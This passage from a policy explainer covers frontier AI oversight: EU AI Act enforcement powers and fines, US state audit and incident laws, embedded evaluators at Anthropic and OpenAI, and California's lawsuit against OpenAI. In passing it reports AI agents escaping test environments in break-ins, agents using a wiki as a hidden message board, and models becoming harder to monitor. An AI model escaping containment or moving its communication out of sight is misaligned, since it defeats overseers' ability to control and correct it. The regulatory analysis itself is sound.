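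An engineer in California could also use the tool, but might have little protection afterwards. European employment rules would not ordinarily apply to a job in San Francisco, and California's frontier law protects reports to recipients such as the state's Attorney General and federal authorities, but not to a foreign regulator. The engineer would be safer reporting to the Attorney General first.

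Article 89 of the AI Act creates a separate complaints procedure for "downstream providers", companies that build their own systems on somebody else's model. They have the right to lodge a complaint with the AI Office. The complaint must describe the facts and the rules that the developer may have broken. The bank that built an assistant on the invented model could use this procedure if the developer refused to explain a dangerous fault. The bank's customers could write to the Office, but Article 89 doesn't give them the right to lodge a formal complaint.

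### Audits and evaluations required by law

Outside examiners may work as evaluators, who test the model itself, or as auditors, who check whether the company did what the law and its own safety framework require. If the invented company had promised to test its model with 5,000 dangerous biology requests before release, an evaluator might write and send them, while an auditor would look for proof that someone had done so.

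| Rule | Outside examination | Who chooses and pays | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Evaluation of the model | The company chooses and normally pays | No qualified evaluator found after an early search, or a model no more dangerous than one already assessed |
| California and New York | None required; large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | The company, if it wants one | Not applicable |
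| Illinois, from 1 January 2028 | Yearly audit of compliance | The company | An equivalent federal audit duty that the state has accepted |

The AI Act does not expressly require an independent evaluator, so a developer that refuses to sign the Code can try to show that its own testing is sufficient. After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed. They must not sue these evaluators for good-faith testing within agreed rules.

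Illinois requires audits, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes as a first for a US state AI law. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after October 2027 has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. Customers will have used the larger version of the hypothetical model, which goes on sale in December 2026, for more than a year before an audit is due.

The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay for the work but can't make the payment depend on the result. It must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents. To protect its secrets, it can require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

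The auditor then reports on whether the company substantially complied, explains any major departures and assesses its internal controls. The report must also disclose conflicts of interest. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit has two weaknesses. It covers the act's section on frameworks, transparency and internal use, but not the separate section on incidents. An auditor would therefore examine the company's plan for handling incidents but would not have to check whether the company reported every incident to the state. The company also sends officials only the redacted report, and they can ask to see it only "with redactions". Yet the act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public disclosure, which suggests that legislators expected the state to obtain some.

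California also considered requiring audits in SB 53, but the final law omitted the requirement. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments in July 2025 would have required yearly audits after a delay to let the young auditing industry grow.

In September 2026 the state instead passed two laws about auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered people may not audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Neither law adds a requirement that frontier developers hire an auditor. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would be setting its own standards while national and international ones were still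 developing.

### Examiners inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An auditor who visits once a year sees mainly what the company has written down. In late 2026, two developers agreed to admit outside examiners for longer periods. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI announced its own in mid-November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's assessors include Transluce, a research nonprofit, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

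| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Independent, but OpenAI can request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR's broad access is valuable because examiners don't always know in advance where a problem will be. If the invented company asked an assessor to study only how well its software monitors agents, the assessor might never see an engineer's message complaining that managers had ignored an alert. Someone with an employee's access could come across it by chance. But four organisations with different methods may catch problems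 that METR alone would miss.

A right to request a delay is formally weaker than a right to impose one, but an assessor that hopes to keep its access may find a request hard to refuse. "Confidential" could also cover much of what happens inside an AI company. The actual scope of the redactions will matter more than the wording of either announcement.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks. The METR staff have similar access but less power. In the United States, resident examiners work for public supervisors, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them. No frontier AI law would stop Anthropic or OpenAI from ending their arrangements with outside examiners.

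### California's AB 1

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would bring California closer to the banking model. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in the State Assembly on 7 December 2026. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, so these companies would no longer choose their own examiners. Her office defines large frontier developers as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development.

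The bill would lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, according to Mowshowitz, so it would cover both versions of the hypothetical model. At the computing price assumed earlier, training the smaller version alone cost about $104 million, probably enough to make the company a large developer.

The bill would also shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and expand the definition of an incident to include loss-of-control events like those of summer 2026. The invented company would then probably have to report the warehouse break-in by 10 a.m. on 21 January even if nobody was hurt. The bill would strengthen whistleblower protection and let Cal OES issue emergency orders, including, according to Newsweek, orders to suspend a model's training, use or release.

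California's Attorney General is among the bill's sponsors, and Mowshowitz "strongly" endorses it, provided its technical problems are fixed. Some OpenAI employees have publicly welcomed it. Their support suggests that embedded evaluators appeal to some people inside the industry, though it does not commit the company.

### Secrets, scarce auditors and paying clients

Developers have good reason to worry about trade secrets. METR will have people inside two direct competitors, and an examiner who learns a training method at one company will still know it when visiting the other. Confidentiality agreements and separate teams reduce the risk. Illinois's rules on reading documents at the company's premises reduce it further, but an auditor who isn't allowed to take notes will find it harder to write a report that others can check.

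Each person with access to a model is another target for spies. Under the EU Code, companies are already expected to plan for attackers inside the organisation, and those plans would need to cover examiners too. But examiners can usually test a model on the company's own machines, under the same monitoring as its staff, so they rarely need to take away a copy of the weights.

The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. *Trust but Verify* illustrates how small the field is. Of its 13 writers, one now works for Cal OES, which receives the incident reports, another for Anthropic and a third for Transluce. One of its advisers has joined OpenAI. None of this implies misconduct, but a strict rule against past connections would exclude many of the people who understand these models.

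The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers fund, argues that the right mix of outside assessment depends on circumstances such as how close a model is to a dangerous capability and how much expertise the company has. This is a sensible way to decide which tests to run, but a less persuasive reason to let companies decide whether to have an outside examiner at all, because a company whose own experts have overlooked a danger most needs one. Delayed start dates, as in Illinois, give auditors time to train and a reason to do so.

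The most serious objection to audits like those in Illinois is that auditors depend on their clients. An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on this year's result may still want to be hired next year. Research on pollution suggests how much this can matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. A randomly selected group of plants instead had auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to checks on some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

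The size of the effect would not carry over to AI, because chimney smoke is much easier to measure than the risk from a model and the experiment changed several things at once. The experiment is still good evidence that letting a company choose and pay its own auditor can distort the results.

California's new registry partly addresses the problem. According to State Senator Jerry McNerney's office, registered auditors will have to meet standards for ethical practice and financial independence. Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators. Standards can exclude an auditor that owns shares in its client, but they can't easily stop auditors from wanting the client to hire them again.

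Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together its founding members to provide the first money. This would make assessors less dependent on any one developer, but if an industry body also decided who received the money, a consistently critical assessor might still lose work.

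Having the state assign evaluators, as in AB 1, deals with the problem more directly. This need not cost taxpayers much, because Illinois and New York already plan to charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, and California could fund evaluators the same way. But the state would have to find enough competent people and rotate them often enough that they did not come to see the company's staff as colleagues.

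## Enforcement and penalties

Outside examiners can discover violations, but only a public authority or a court can fine a developer or take its model off the market. In the EU, the Commission has had both powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. California's Attorney General has to persuade a judge to impose a penalty. By early December, the Commission had announced no fine, restriction or recall, and no court had ruled on the lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November.

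### How the EU can escalate

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can begin by requesting the documents that the AI Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. Each request must state its purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for their answers.

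Suppose the invented developer reports that its filters stop 95 per cent of dangerous biology requests but leaves out a later test in which they stopped only 80 per cent. The Commission could fine the company for the misleading answer even if the model itself complied with the Act.

If the answers aren't enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel, and in that case it doesn't have to ask for documents first. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests and can request access to the model through an API (the connection other software uses to reach it) or to the source code. It can also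 request access through other "appropriate technical means", a phrase that is probably broad enough to include a version of the model without its filters.

The European Commission can then request three kinds of measures, according to its *Article 93* page. It can require a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

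The duty to test the most advanced models is in Article 55, which the first of these powers doesn't mention. If the hypothetical developer had skipped its tests, the Commission could fine it. The Commission could require the company to reduce a risk only if the AI Office's own evaluation had raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but a restriction or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, these rules would let the Commission take a model off the market without having evaluated it, though a court would probably want strong evidence for such a drastic step.

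Before requesting any measure, the AI Office can hold formal talks with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, for instance by limiting laboratory advice to vetted customers, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case. This would often suit both sides, because the company avoids a ban and officials get a safeguard without years of litigation.

The last power is the fine. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum is

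the higher of 3% × annual worldwide turnover and €15 million

The invented developer has a turnover of 2 billion euros, so its maximum fine is 3 per cent of that, or 60 million euros. The fixed alternative of 15 million euros is higher only for companies with turnover below 500 million. The same maximum applies whether a company breaks the Act's rules on these models, answers a request badly, refuses access to a model or ignores a measure, as long as it acted intentionally or negligently.

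Before fining a company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Commission must also consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which the EU uses elsewhere to charge a company for each day it fails to comply, but it doesn't specify their amount or when they are due. A developer that ignored a recall might therefore face only another ordinary fine.

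### Penalties in the United States and Asia

Under California's frontier law, the Attorney General can seek penalties when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. The statute has no rule for counting violations. If the invented developer released a model that had failed the filter test in its framework, its lawyers would call this one violation, while the state might argue that each day of sales was a separate violation.

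From January 2027, New York's maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the state's Attorney General will bring the cases. Illinois's rules on frameworks and audits will not apply until 2028. Congress could still override all three state laws.

South Korea's fines are much smaller, at most 30 million won (about 18,000 euros) under CSET's translation of the AI Basic Act. A company can be fined for not appointing a required local representative, not telling users that they are dealing with AI, or disobeying an order from the science ministry to stop or correct a violation. A company that broke the safety duties could therefore be fined only if it also disobeyed such an order. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year from 22 January 2026, during which it will not normally impose fines. If the invented developer launched in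 December without a representative, it would probably not be fined for the first month.

China's Interim Measures leave most fines to older laws on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning or order changes, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the breach is serious.

The table compares the maximum fines with the invented developer's revenue, assuming that a euro is worth 1.15 dollars or 1,700 won.

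| Law | Highest fine | Time the developer needs to earn it | Power to stop sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 60 million euros | 11 days | Yes |
| California SB 53 | 1 million dollars per violation | Under 4 hours | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | 3 million dollars for a repeated violation | Under 12 hours | Only for lack of a disclosure statement |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 30 million won | About 5 minutes | Orders to stop or correct a violation |

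The EU figure applies to both versions of the model, while the California and New York figures apply only to the version trained with 2×10^26 operations. California would have to prove 69 violations, each with the maximum penalty, to match the largest EU fine. The gap widens with a company's revenue. A developer with revenue of 30 billion euros could owe the EU 900 million euros, while California's limit would still be 1 million dollars per violation.

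### Whether the threat is large enough

Whether a fine deters a company depends on the chance of having to pay it and on how much the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose the invented developer finds faulty filters in November, and a proper retest would delay the launch by four weeks and cost 20 million euros in profit. If the maximum fine is 60 million euros, a developer that considers only money would find the retest worthwhile only if the Commission had at least a one-in-three chance of catching it and imposing that maximum. In California, the penalty for a single violation would be less than the profit lost to the delay, even if the Attorney General were certain to win.

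Companies have reasons to comply besides fines. A public case can drive away customers such as banks, and lawyers may obtain internal messages that embarrass the managers who wrote them. Small fines can work well for simple duties, because hardly any company would risk a lawsuit to avoid publishing a transparency report it has already written. Small fines are weakest where compliance is expensive, such as when a company has to postpone a launch or hold a model back.

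A market ban can cost a developer more than a fine. If a third of the invented developer's revenue came from EU customers using this model, a withdrawal would cost it about 56 million euros a month, so after five weeks it would have lost more revenue than the largest possible fine. Unlike a fine, a ban also stops new customers from getting a dangerous model, but it can do little about weights that people have already downloaded or a model that the company keeps for its own staff.

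Withdrawing a model would also hurt customers. The bank that built an assistant on the model would lose access at short notice, and officials who expect thousands of such complaints may hesitate to order a withdrawal. The power to restrict a model partly solves this problem, because the Commission could, for example, ask the company to remove only the model's ability to act as an agent. The US export controls of June 2026 are the clearest evidence of how quickly a ban can take effect, since Anthropic disabled both models the same day.

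### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the extra questions that the office asked developers of models with systemic risk. His firm represents model developers in the EU, so he has direct knowledge of the requests but also a commercial interest in making them sound demanding.

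More than 30 companies received requests, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Some questions concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency. Most of the recipients had not yet been in informal contact with the AI Office, so it probably wanted to hear from companies it knew little about. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that this was the first use of the new powers but did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

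The Commission then demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents at both companies, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. The AI Office had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In November the Commission's spokesperson said the questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

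Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

Any case would be difficult. Lawyers already disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would focus the case on the companies' planning rather than the break-ins. OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for a July break-in because Article 101 did not yet apply.

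A late report might be easier to prove. Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about this for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September. Cornelißen notes that the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived.

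### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws that are much older than frontier AI. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code covers public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a whole community shares.

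The caption doesn't cite SB 53. The state could still bring SB 53 into the case, because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes. But the older laws don't require Bonta to show that the break-in created a catastrophic risk, which would be hard when nobody was hurt.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment with known flaws and missed signs that agents had already escaped. He says the company learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. He also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising strict controls. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri pointed to the detailed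 reports OpenAI has published since July and to its stronger safeguards.

The state wants penalties of 2,500 dollars for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be

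80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than the limit for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements to customers instead. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related advertising law, counting each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh implants as a separate violation.

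The state also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. Its most important request is probably for court orders to change how OpenAI works. For example, a judge could require the company to isolate its test environments properly before the next experiment. SB 53 sets no such standard, and the order would cover models that OpenAI has never released.

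Florida had already sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the release and marketing of ChatGPT, including to children (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). California's case is mainly about what happened before release.

### Too few people to check the answers

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began, as Stan reported in July, about a third of what the drafters of the Code's safety chapter had wanted. More than 30 companies were answering the first requests, so the unit had about one person per company, although other officials handle copyright. If a thorough evaluation of one model took six people a month, the unit could test six models at a time, with nobody left to read the Model Reports. The Commission can hire outside experts to ease some of this workload,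 and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

Other EU bodies can also help. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. But Article 92 gives the Commission, not ENISA, the power to demand access, so ENISA probably needed the companies' consent.

A small staff has to rely heavily on developers' own reports. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). He wants the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI did notify the EU of the break-in under the Act, but officials still need some way to check a company's own account.

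The California case suggests how much such accounts can leave out. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. The two figures may use different definitions, and no court has examined them yet. But the larger one came out in an investigation in which the state used subpoenas, which is good evidence for giving regulators the power to demand information. Bonta says OpenAI otherwise answered mostly with public material and redacted messages. In the EU, an incomplete answer to a formal request could itself lead to a fine.

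National authorities are further behind. The AI Act required each member state to set up a single contact point for market supervision by 2 August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of one by March 2026. The delay matters more to the bank's job applicants than to the invented developer, because national authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, while the AI Office supervises the developer's model directly. The duties for high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027, which gives the other countries time to catch up.

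### Demands for fuller enforcement

In November's open letter to EU leaders, civil society groups ask the Commission to go beyond information requests and use all its powers where necessary, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

The Commission denies that it is holding back. On 11 September Regnier told reporters that the Act is "fully enforced" and that it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. In October Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps".

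Officials had so far only asked questions under the law, so "fully enforced" is too strong. But four months without a fine is weak evidence that the Commission is unwilling to impose one. The Commission must hear the company first, and a court could overturn a decision that skipped this step. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of 120 million euros, two years later.

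The critics' argument for faster enforcement is stronger for AI than for social networks, because developers replace their models quickly. If the Commission opened a case against the hypothetical developer in January 2027 and took as long as it did with X, it would decide in early 2029. By then the company would probably have stopped selling the model, so any penalty would come too late to protect anyone from the breach.
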